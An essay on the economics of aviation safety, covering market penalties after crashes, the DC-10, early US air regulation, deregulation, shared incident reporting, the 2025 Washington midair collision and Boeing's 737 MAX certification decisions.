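A passenger who is afraid to fly with one airline can choose another or give up the trip. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) found evidence of both responses in the share prices of airlines that had not crashed. It compared each airline's share price movement with how much its markets overlapped with those of the crashed airline. The crashed airline's closest competitors should gain the most if passengers switch, while even airlines that share no routes with it should lose if people fly less.

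A passenger who switches airlines after a crash moves money from the airline that crashed to a competitor, which rewards the safer firm if the crash was a sign of carelessness. A passenger who decides not to fly costs careful airlines money too, which adds to the collective action problem. If he drives instead, he probably also increases his own risk.

Later studies suggest that whether competitors gain or lose from a crash depends on the crash and the airline. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that competitors' shares rose after crashes with few deaths and fell after large disasters. *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety*, which covers American fares and passenger numbers from 1984 to 1997, found that after a large airline had a crash, other large airlines gained no passengers and small ones lost some. Borenstein and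 Zimmerman could hardly detect any change in demand for other airlines. So it is far from clear that a safe airline would win many customers when a competitor crashes.

### The DC-10

Passengers may also fear a type of aircraft, whichever airline flies it. On 25 May 1979 an engine tore loose from an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago, and 273 people died. McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-10, lost roughly 10% of its stock-market value, or about $100 million, in the first four days. Its shares fell by another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American safety regulator, withdrew the aircraft's certificate and grounded every DC-10 in the country.

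Evidence then emerged that improper maintenance had probably caused the accident, and the shares recovered at least part of their losses, though how much is in dispute. Rose reports a study that put the net loss at 14–22% on various dates in July. An attempt to reproduce it gave results from a gain of 1% to a loss of 21%, none statistically different from zero.

Passengers soon went back to the DC-10. In *After the Crash*, Barnett and Lofaso (1983) compared market shares on 18 routes six months before and six months after the crash, and found no detectable resistance to flying the aircraft. Their method could not show what frightened passengers would have done in June 1979, when American DC-10s were grounded.

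Those first weeks were easier to study after the Sioux City crash ten years later, because the DC-10 kept flying. Barnett, Menighetti and Prete (1992), in *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash*, studied reservations from travel agencies in five states. In the first few weeks, more than a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 chose another aircraft. Within two months, bookings were back to within 10% of the expected level. Airlines apparently did not cut DC-10 fares to win passengers back, so travellers seem to have either changed their minds or forgotten about the crash.

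Investors in McDonnell Douglas hardly reacted to the Sioux City crash, even though early reports blamed the design of the hydraulic system in its DC-10. The company's shares fell by 0.9% on the first trading day after the crash, compared with 0.7% for the market, and then rose over the following week.

In 1979 the regulator grounded the aircraft and McDonnell Douglas's shares lost a lot of value, but passengers' habits had not detectably changed six months later. In 1989 many passengers avoided the aircraft for a few weeks, but the regulator did not ground it and the shares lost almost no value. This suggests that the regulator cost McDonnell Douglas more than frightened passengers did. Withdrawing the certificate stopped airlines from using their aircraft and raised the possibility that McDonnell Douglas would have to make expensive changes before it could sell any more.

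The airlines' share prices support the same conclusion. When the FAA announced its decision, American's shares fell by 5.3% and those of other airlines with DC-10s by 2.9%, while airlines without them were unaffected. The fall after the crash itself had been only about 2%, which could have been chance. Mansur, Cochran and Froio (1989) similarly found that investors distinguished between airlines by how many DC-10s they owned, as one would expect if investors mainly feared that aircraft would stand idle.

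Two crashes are too few to settle the matter, and these two are not fully comparable. By 1989 McDonnell Douglas had almost finished building the DC-10, so it had fewer future sales to lose. In 1979 it was still trying to sell the DC-10 to airlines, which know far more about aircraft than passengers do. The Air Current, an aviation news service, quotes a diplomatic cable in which Turkish Airlines conceded that it could not justify buying the DC-10 during the controversy. Deliveries fell from 41 in 1980 to 25 in 1981 and 11 in 1982. The company's president told shareholders that it had lost at least some of the sales because of the Chicago crash and its aftermath. But the early 1980s were a bad time to sell any large airliner, and Lockheed decided in 1981 to stop making its competing TriStar.

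In *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (1987), Chalk used a larger number of crashes to try to separate the market's penalty from those imposed by regulators and courts. He found that manufacturers lost an average of $21.3 million when a fatal crash cast doubt on the aircraft's structure, and argued that regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss. Rose doubts that the average means much. It covers only 19 accidents, and the 1979 crash probably accounts for a good part of it. Chalk's data showed no statistically significant loss for Boeing or Lockheed.

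### More recent crashes

Studies with larger samples have found similar results. *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*, by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, cites an earlier study of 138 disasters between 1962 and 2003, in which airlines' shares fell by an average of 2.8% within one trading day and aircraft makers' by 0.8%. In the paper's own sample of 610 incidents from 1995 to 2019, share prices became much more volatile in the ten days after an incident, especially when many people had died, but returned to normal within sixty days.

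The penalty does not always fall only on the firm responsible. *The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2021) found that the makers of the engines on crashed aircraft lost an average of 1.64% of their share value in one day, even when the engines had nothing to do with the crash. Building a better engine would not have prevented the losses in those cases.

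Investors distinguished more between companies in 2024. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) examined eight non-fatal incidents over six months. Boeing's shares fell, while those of its competitors Airbus and Embraer rose. Airline shares as a group showed no significant effect, but shares in airlines with mostly Boeing fleets fell.

In January 2025 a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided with an Army helicopter over Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. American's shares traded 2.5% lower the next day and 4.5% lower after four days, according to Salon. The 2.5% fall is close to the average in the older studies, but neither figure is adjusted for movements in the wider market, and an airline's shares can move that far without a crash. Salon quoted an analyst who expected no long-term effect on American's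 shares or on demand for air travel. Investors may also have expected others to share the blame.

Large airlines also have some protection when a regional company operates the flight. After a jet belonging to Comair, a feeder airline for Delta, crashed in 2006, an analyst pointed out in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Crash scares may mean travel dip* (2006) that the crash was Comair's even though the ticket had Delta's name on it.

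### How much of the harm the airline bears

Comparing these losses with the harm requires putting a price on the deaths. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. The economist Kip Viscusi reviewed the research in 1993 and found that most estimates were between $3 million and $7 million in 1990 dollars.

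The table uses $5 million, Borenstein and Zimmerman's average loss of $12 million, and the average loss of $31 million that Mitchell and Maloney found over two days after pilot-error crashes.

| Deaths in the crash | Harm from the deaths | s if the airline loses $12 million | s if the airline loses $31 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $100 million | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 50 | $250 million | 0.05 | 0.12 |
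| 100 | $500 million | 0.02 | 0.06 |

For a crash that kills 50 people, the fall in share value is about 5–12% of the harm. Valuing each death at $3 million would raise every s in the table by two-thirds, and valuing it at $7 million would lower every s by a little under a third. The table probably exaggerates how fast s falls as deaths rise, because Ho and his co-authors found that airlines lose more when more people die. If an airline lost $100 million in profit because passengers stayed away, s for 50 deaths would be 0.4, but share prices give little support for so large a loss. Borenstein and Zimmerman judged the airline's loss "quite small relative to the total social cost of the accident".

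These figures leave out most of the compensation that families receive, because the insurer pays it and the airline's share price need not fall as a result. The airline has already paid for this insurance through its premiums. Premiums based on each airline's own risk would raise its s above the figures in the table, while premiums based on the whole industry's record would add much less.

Even with perfectly adjusted premiums, compensation would cover only part of the harm. Salon puts payments per passenger at $2.4 million to $4.1 million, while the federal Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at more than $13 million, so compensation would add between 0.2 and 0.3 to s. Adding that to the table's 5–12% for a crash with 50 deaths gives roughly 0.25 to 0.45. This is only a rough guide to what an airline might bear under well-designed insurance, because the figures come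 from different decades.

Share prices are also an imperfect guide to what managers and staff care about. They reflect the profit investors expect, but not a pilot's desire to avoid dying in a crash. They may also fall for reasons that give managers no useful incentive. Scheraga and Ornstein (1991), in *Market forces and airline safety*, attribute the large price movements after accidents to investors' use of airline shares for short-term trading, and conclude that these movements provide no direct motive for safer operation.

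Rose raises the deeper difficulty that small average losses after accidents don't show whether passengers punish carelessness. Passengers know that even a careful airline will occasionally crash, so one accident may give them no reason to think worse of it. If they would abandon an airline they knew had become careless, that threat might keep every airline careful, and the crashes that still happened would be mostly bad luck and cost little. But losses would also be small if passengers never noticed carelessness.

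ValuJet, a discount airline, may be an example of the severe penalty that Rose has in mind. One of its jets crashed in the Florida Everglades in 1996, killing 110 people. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that the crash nearly destroyed the company, which changed its name to AirTran and brought in new managers. An airline that knew of this would have good reason to avoid a reputation like ValuJet's, even if the average crash costs little. But the FAA also grounded ValuJet for more than three months that year, so its losses, like McDonnell Douglas's in 1979, do not show what passengers would have done on their own.

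## Airline competition, common rules and shared accident data

In the early 1920s anyone in the United States could buy a surplus warplane and sell rides in it, as the travelling stunt pilots known as barnstormers did, because no federal law required a licence for the pilot or an inspection of the aircraft. The *Aircraft Year Book*, an industry annual, attributed about two-thirds of the fatal accidents of 1924 to barnstormers. Histories of the period often report that unregulated commercial flying had one death for every 13,500 miles, while the government's own air mail service, which strictly controlled its pilots and aircraft, had one for every 463,000. The first figure can only be rough, since nobody logged the barnstormers' miles.

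The first airlines had to sell tickets to people who had read about those crashes. They faced public scepticism, inadequate aircraft, and a lack of airports, marked routes and liability insurance, according to Downs in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. Fire insurers had written the early rules for electrical wiring and paid for the testing laboratory, but no insurers did the same for flying, so the industry turned to the government.

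President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs considers this not quite accurate, and the industry was too divided to agree on much. But the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile of the lawyer who helped draft the Act, reports that firms with commercial interests in flying pressed for federal safety standards. Another official history, *A Historical Perspective*, explains that industry leaders thought the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without them. Government agencies tend to describe their own creation as popular, but Hoover's remark dates from the time and also suggests that the industry wanted regulation.

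### What a careful airline gains from rules

Suppose ten airlines of equal size share a market, and any crash costs them $1 million in total because it frightens passengers away from all ten equally. Nine of them are careful and average one crash each every ten years, while the tenth averages one a year. Together the ten average 1.9 crashes a year, and each airline loses $190,000 a year. If a rule makes the tenth airline as careful as the others, the average falls to one crash a year and each airline loses $100,000 a year.

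The nine careful airlines each gain $90,000 a year without changing anything they do. The careless one gains the same, but it would not have reformed voluntarily if reform cost it more than $90,000, even though its carelessness was costing the industry $900,000. This is the collective action problem again, and a compulsory minimum standard solves it.

A careful airline may also welcome rules for the less admirable reason that they raise a cheaper competitor's costs. An established firm with this motive would ask for stricter rules than safety justifies. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart, and the same doubt applies to the AI developers who now call for common rules.

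The industry also wanted measures that had little to do with restraining careless operators. The *1926 Air Commerce Act* directed the Secretary of Commerce to foster air commerce and to establish airways with navigation aids, which no single airline could have paid for and kept to itself. By January 1929 the government had lit a route across the continent, so mail planes could fly it at night. Section 3 of the Act also limited the registration of private aircraft to those owned by American citizens.

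The first regulations, issued on the last day of 1926, required aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce to carry a licence and an identification number. Pilots and mechanics needed licences too, and anyone who failed to apply could be fined $500. But according to Congressional Digest, the rate of fatal airline crashes per mile stayed high after the laws of the 1920s, with pilot error and weather among the main causes. The rate fell later, as aircraft, maintenance and navigation improved.

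The new regulator also did not help passengers tell good airlines from bad ones. It investigated accidents but kept its findings secret, and came under heavy pressure to publish them only after the football coach Knute Rockne died in a crash in 1931. Such secrecy preserves information asymmetry, and passengers who cannot learn which airline was at fault have more reason to fear all of them.

In the 1920s, many people were still deciding whether to fly at all, so airlines plausibly supported common rules because they feared that one airline's crash would drive passengers away from all of them. It is less clear whether this fear still mattered once flying became routine, because studies of later crashes disagree on whether the airline's competitors also lose passengers.

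### Profit margins and accidents

A minimum standard matters more if competition pushes airlines down towards it. Competition lowers fares and profits, and an airline with low profits might take less care for at least three reasons. It may lack the cash for training and maintenance. If it is close to bankruptcy, its owners may have little left to lose, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Or, by Klein and Leffler's reasoning, it may expect too little future profit for its reputation to be worth protecting.

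The best-known test of whether airlines' profits are linked to their accident rates is Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990). She collected data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Earlier studies covered fewer airlines and years, and had found no clear link because accidents are so rare. Even in her sample, the average airline had only 1.35 accidents a year, 0.17 of them fatal.

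She used a Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events. In simplified form it is:

expected accidents = departures × e^(a + b × last year's operating margin + other factors)

The operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident reduces profit, so a comparison within the same year could confuse cause and effect. The other factors included the length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and anything that changed for all airlines from one year to the next.

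Her main estimate of b was −0.97. A rise of five percentage points in the margin, for example from 5% to 10%, is therefore associated with about 5% fewer accidents the next year (e^(−0.97 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95). For fatal accidents, the reduction was more than 15%. The estimate for all accidents was imprecise. If profit made no difference, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7% of the time.

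The link between profit and safety became stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years. This makes it more likely that low profit itself reduces safety, and less likely that the link exists only because good managers both make money and prevent accidents.

Rose found the link between profit margins and safety mainly at smaller airlines, where five extra percentage points of margin went with 10–13% fewer accidents. She found no clear effect for the largest airlines, but from the accident data alone she could not rule out that the effect was the same for airlines of all sizes. The difference was much clearer in reports of incidents, which are hazardous events that did not end in an accident. At small airlines, each extra point of margin went with 4–8% fewer reported incidents. But airlines decide what to report as an incident. International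 flights had only 1–5% as many reported incidents as comparable domestic ones, which Rose suspects was at least partly due to under-reporting.

Large airlines may be more consistently careful because they can borrow more easily in a bad year, because the public knows more about them, or because the regulator watches them more closely, but Rose could not tell which. Her study also measures the effect of profit, and she cautions that it is not an argument for or against deregulation.

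In the same data, accident rates fell by about 7% a year for reasons common to all airlines. If competition took five percentage points off every airline's margin, the resulting rise in accidents would cancel about eight months of that improvement. The setback could be longer for fatal accidents.

### After deregulation

Deregulation in 1978 ended federal control of fares and routes, but the FAA kept its control of safety.

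According to McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (1991), major airlines averaged 46.5 accidents a year on domestic routes from 1955 to 1977 and 21.6 a year from 1978 to 1990. Fatal accidents fell from 6.3 to 3.8 a year, although people were flying far more. McKenzie was arguing for further deregulation, and his comparison of averages cannot show that earlier deregulation had made flying safer, because accidents had been falling since the 1950s. Rose's 1991 survey makes a fairer comparison by extending the 1955–77 trend forward. She found that later accident rates stayed close to that trend, though the rates for 1987–90 were slightly above it.

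The economists Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn found that accidents within airlines' control became relatively less common after deregulation, the opposite of what we would expect if airlines had cut corners. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, the accident rate of the established airlines fell by 54%, and the rate of accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%. Another study, of 42 jet engines at seven airlines, found that after deregulation the engines went longer between workshop visits but were no more likely to shut down.

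Airlines that entered the market after 1978 had a mixed safety record. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins estimated that a passenger's risk of death in 1979–86 was one in 870,000 flights on new jet airlines, against one in 11.8 million on established ones. That thirteenfold difference depends on three crashes, and 16 of the 19 new airlines had no passenger deaths. Most studies that counted all accidents instead of deaths found the new airlines no worse, and one found an accident rate less than half that of the established airlines, possibly because regulators inspected newcomers more closely. The new airlines had a higher rate of pilot-error accidents, 0.60 per million departures against 0.16. Three crashes are too few to conclude much from, but inexperienced crews are a plausible cause of the extra risk.

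Commuter airlines, which flew smaller aircraft to smaller towns, were a clearer problem. From 1979 to 1985 they had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 on the major airlines. After deregulation they took over many routes that jets had given up. The larger commuter airlines that did so were safer than the rest and made fewer stops, so the gap was smaller on those routes, with 0.87 deaths per million trips compared with 0.60 for jets. Driving the same routes would have caused about two deaths per million trips.

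In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines. The new rules required better-qualified pilots, more crew training and better maintenance, and for the first time listed the minimum equipment for a commuter flight. The commuter airlines' passenger fatality rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the reduction came in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the new rules addressed. The rules are therefore a likely cause, although the stronger commuter companies were also expanding at the time.

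Allegheny Airlines, later USAir, had commuter partners that reached a high safety standard before the new rules. Their safety record in 1970–80 matched that of the jets, and Rose doubts that easier routes or better aircraft fully explain it. Allegheny's name was on the service, so it probably had a commercial reason to insist on care, and unlike a passenger, it could inspect a partner's maintenance and training.

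Cheaper flights may also have saved lives on the roads. McKenzie and a colleague estimated that deregulation drew enough people out of their cars to prevent almost 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose found the implied shift implausibly large, but noted that a fifth of it would still save more than 300 lives a year, more than the number of airline passengers killed in any of the preceding ten years. A more conservative calculation by McKenzie gives only 27. On any of these estimates, rules that raise fares also increase road deaths, because some people drive instead of flying.

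### Why rivals share their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn TWA's.

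Near-misses are far more common than crashes, so they can reveal a danger before anyone dies. Pilots are often the only people who know about them, and a pilot who reports one may be admitting to a mistake. The FAA learned by accident how much the risk of punishment affects reporting. It recorded 559 near-misses between aircraft in 1965. It then promised immunity from penalties to those who reported, and in 1968 the count reached 2,230. After it withdrew the promise, McKenzie reports, the count fell from 1,350 in 1971 to 231 in 1972. That 83% drop probably reflects less reporting, since nothing suggests that flying became that much safer in a year.

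In 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect safety reports in its place. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty if someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Airlines later set up their own reporting programmes, in which a committee from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews each report. Many airlines also analyse data from flight recorders. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) system pools these reports and flight data across the industry.

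Airlines lose little by sharing safety data, because they seldom compete on safety. If the data helps a competitor avoid flying into a mountain, the airline that shared it loses no passengers and avoids a crash that might have frightened some of them. Airlines would be less willing to share data that could be used in advertisements, court cases or prosecutions, so the pooled data usually leaves out their names.

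The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed in the late 1990s, uses this kind of information to choose precautions. Its members study accidents and incidents, estimate how much risk each possible precaution would remove, and agree to adopt the most useful ones, largely without new regulations. The team aimed to cut the fatality rate of American commercial aviation by 80% in ten years. The FAA later estimated that fatality risk fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008.

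The team was not responsible for all of the 83% reduction, which the FAA also attributes to new aircraft, regulations and other work. There was no similar group of airlines outside the scheme to compare with. As a rough check, if the accident rate had kept falling by 7% a year, as it did in Rose's older data, it would have halved in ten years without any such team. The 83% reduction is much larger, but deaths vary much more from year to year than accidents do.

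### The collision near Washington

In January 2025, an American Airlines flight operated by PSA Airlines collided with an Army helicopter near Washington's Reagan National Airport. It was the first major fatal crash of a U.S. passenger airline since 2009. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that plenty of data had pointed to the danger. NTSB chair Homendy (2026) presented their analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

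| Evidence of danger near the airport | What it recorded | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' confidential reports to airlines | 85 close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 | PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports; the FAA's air traffic division had limited access |
| Collision warnings in cockpits that told pilots to climb or descend | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles, April 2023 to March 2025 | ASIAS could obtain the ground-receiver data but did not actively monitor it |
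| Automated FAA system for spotting risky traffic | 390 times a month, an aeroplane and a helicopter within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet of height, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA staff reviewed the alerts mainly for rule violations; PSA had no access |
| FAA radar records | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA did not use them to track close encounters |

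The automated FAA system produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The Army took no part in ASIAS and did not monitor its helicopters' flight data. Its pilots had filed no reports of near midair collisions in the area. Helicopter crews often did not know that they had set off a warning in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

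After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing the helicopter route there, Route 4. They repeated the suggestion in later years, but the FAA did not act on it. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the pilots' chart. It refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet over the eastern riverbank would pass about 75 feet below a jet landing on runway 33. On the night of the collision, the helicopter was above that limit, and the two aircraft met at about 278 feet. The helicopter's pilots had said they could see the jet and would keep clear of it. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, although enough staff were present to divide the work.

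In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB says the probable cause was that the FAA put a helicopter route so close to a landing path and failed to review routes and data or act on recommendations, and that the air traffic system relied too much on pilots seeing and avoiding one another. It also names as causes the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the controllers' workload and the Army's failure to warn its pilots about altimeter errors. It lists the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor.

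The airlines contributed too. The NTSB found that their scheduling practices and an unsustainable rate of arrivals had strained the control tower and reduced safety over time. Each airline kept all the revenue from adding a flight at a popular hour, but shared the extra congestion with everyone else using the airport. No airline could have solved this by scheduling fewer flights, because a competitor might have added flights instead. The NTSB recommended that the FAA limit airline takeoffs and landings at the airport in each half-hour.

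Better equipment might also have helped. An NTSB simulation suggested that a system using position signals from other aircraft could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the warning they received. The NTSB had long urged the FAA to require receivers for these signals, but in November 2024 the FAA replied that the existing requirements were adequate.

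Confidential reporting had mostly worked as intended, since pilots and controllers filed hundreds of reports over the years. The weak point was the two organisations that could move the route, neither of which could lose passengers to a competitor. PSA had a strong commercial interest in avoiding a collision, but it lacked the most useful data and could not redraw the airspace. The FAA did not remove the dangerous section of the route from its charts until March 2025, after the collision.

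### How far markets and rules can be separated

No country has run a large jet airline industry without safety regulation, so we cannot directly measure how competition alone would affect safety. The American reform of 1978 comes closest to an experiment, but it deregulated fares and routes and left the safety rules in place. It supports the claim that airlines can compete hard on price without a measurable rise in accident rates when a regulator sets minimum safety standards.

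Rose's reasoning explains why ordinary accident figures do not help much either. Market incentives alone determine an airline's safety spending only if it would choose to spend more than the FAA requires. If the required minimum is higher than what airlines would choose, a well-run airline and a reluctant one may both spend about that amount, and we cannot tell from their accident rates which would have been careful without the requirement.

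Technology makes it even harder to separate private from public contributions to safety. Reliable jet engines prevent cancelled flights as well as crashes, so manufacturers would have had reason to improve them even if passengers had never worried about dying. Radar and navigation beacons depended much more on public money. Even enforcement is partly private, because the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft.

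The case for common rules is strongest for firms that are small, new or short of money, and for shared resources such as crowded airspace, where one firm's care cannot make up for what the others do. Large, well-known airlines bear the costs of accidents in several ways, and their safety seems to depend little on how profitable they are from year to year. Smaller airlines took less care when money was short, and commuter airlines became much safer after the FAA raised the minimum safety standards they had to meet.

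## The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing was a large, established company with plenty of money when it designed the 737 MAX. From 2013 to 2019 it paid $17.4 billion in dividends and spent $43.1 billion buying back shares. By the time the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, airlines had ordered more than 3,600. The rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing's profit on each at $12 million to $15 million, so the orders were worth roughly $43 billion to $54 billion in future profit. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, few firms have had a stronger reason to be careful, yet Boeing sold the aircraft with a dangerous flaw in its flight controls.

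These figures and much of what the public knows about Boeing's decisions come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its judgments are harsh. But it draws on two dozen interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and many of the most damaging details come from Boeing's own emails and minutes.

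### Racing the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees he did not expect to put new engines on the 737 and that Boeing should probably build an entirely new aircraft instead. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing's chief executive that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus.

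Boeing changed its mind within months. An industry analyst estimated that putting new engines on the old design would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft. In August 2011 Boeing announced the updated 737, with commitments from five airlines for 496 planes.

Airlines would save money if their 737 pilots could move to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing made this a design objective, and in December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

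In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a computed airspeed reading, which Boeing's 787 already had, to the MAX as a check on the ordinary instruments. Managers refused because of the cost and because the FAA might then have required simulator training.

### A system that relied on one sensor

The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS reacted to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down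 in normal flight.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

In 2015 an employee also asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed, but Boeing did not redo its analysis of possible failures. After a test flight that June, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague thought not, but said a pilot could fight the system and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position, much as happened in both crashes.

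Pilots also lacked a warning that Boeing had promised them. An alert was supposed to appear when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80% of MAXs because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing found the fault in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

### Inspectors on Boeing's payroll

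The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees, called authorised representatives, check designs on its behalf. They know the aircraft better than most government inspectors could, and the FAA would need many more engineers to do the work itself. But Boeing's representatives were paid and promoted by the company they were checking, whereas UL's factory inspectors worked for the laboratory. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

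Boeing's representatives had the information the FAA needed. At least four knew about the 10-second test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, but Boeing's test pilots dismissed his concerns, and he did not pass them on to the FAA. The committee acknowledges that some of these omissions broke no FAA rule.

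Hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

That August the FAA provisionally accepted training on a computer, which it expected to take about two hours. Some foreign airlines still wanted simulator sessions, and Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 talked at least one out of it. He told a colleague in December 2017 that he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$".

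### Flying on after the first crash

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS had also pushed the nose down on the aircraft's previous flight, but a third pilot in the cockpit had told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabiliser.

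Others had made mistakes as well. The captain of the earlier flight did not record that he had used the switches. The refurbished sensor came from a Florida repair shop that later lost its FAA certificate over poor records and inadequate equipment. But airlines and repair shops will always make some mistakes, and an aircraft that can crash because of one bad sensor can tolerate very few of them.

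In early November Boeing and the FAA issued advice to pilots that did not mention MCAS by name. Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later, after they asked about it. In December the FAA estimated that, without a correction, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

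Even 15 crashes, spread over decades, imply little danger in any one month, which may help explain the decision. If 3,600 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to one per 7,200 aircraft-years. Boeing had delivered at most about 250 MAXs by the time of the Lion Air crash, so in the next four and a half months they would fly about 90 aircraft-years, with a little over a 1% chance of another crash. The MAX's record suggested a much higher risk, because the Lion Air crash had come after probably fewer than 200 aircraft-years. At one crash per 200 aircraft-years, the chance of a second crash in the same period was more than one in three. A single crash is weak evidence, and pilots now had some warning, but the gap between the two estimates was a good reason to distrust the lower one.

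In January 2019 Boeing still argued that it had been right to leave MCAS out of the training manual, and it asked the FAA to require only printed training material on the system. On 10 March, another false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

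### What the gamble was worth

In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crisis at about $18 billion (Catchpole, 2020, *In the wake of Boeing's historic loss*). Half of this was new: $2.6 billion in concessions to customers, $2.6 billion in extra production costs and $4 billion for restarting production and deliveries. Some analysts thought this was too low. One expected concessions to airlines alone to reach $18 billion, and another expected costs of at least $21 billion, not counting the expense of stopping and restarting production. Boeing's total also predates a 2025 deal with prosecutors that required it to pay or invest another $1.1 billion.

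Suppose a manager had compared these costs with the penalty promised to Southwest, and assume that simulator training would have prevented the disaster. If q is the additional chance of disaster without the training, avoiding it pays as long as

q × cost of the disaster < gain from avoiding training.

A gain of $200 million breaks even against a possible cost of $18 billion when the chance of that cost is 1.1%. A manager who believed the chance was one in a thousand would have expected to lose $18 million and save $200 million.

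| Gain from avoiding training | Cost of the disaster | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million (Southwest's firm orders) | $18 billion | 1.1% |
| $400 million (firm orders and options) | $18 billion | 2.2% |
| $400 million plus the profit on 360 other aircraft | $18 billion | 26–32% |
| $200 million | $1 billion (one crash, no grounding) | 20% |

The third row is based on the assumption that a training requirement would have lost Boeing a tenth of its orders. Nobody knows the true number, but Boeing advertised the lack of simulator training to other airlines, so the Southwest clause accounted for only part of the gain from avoiding the requirement. The last row uses an invented cost to show how much depended on regulators grounding the aircraft.

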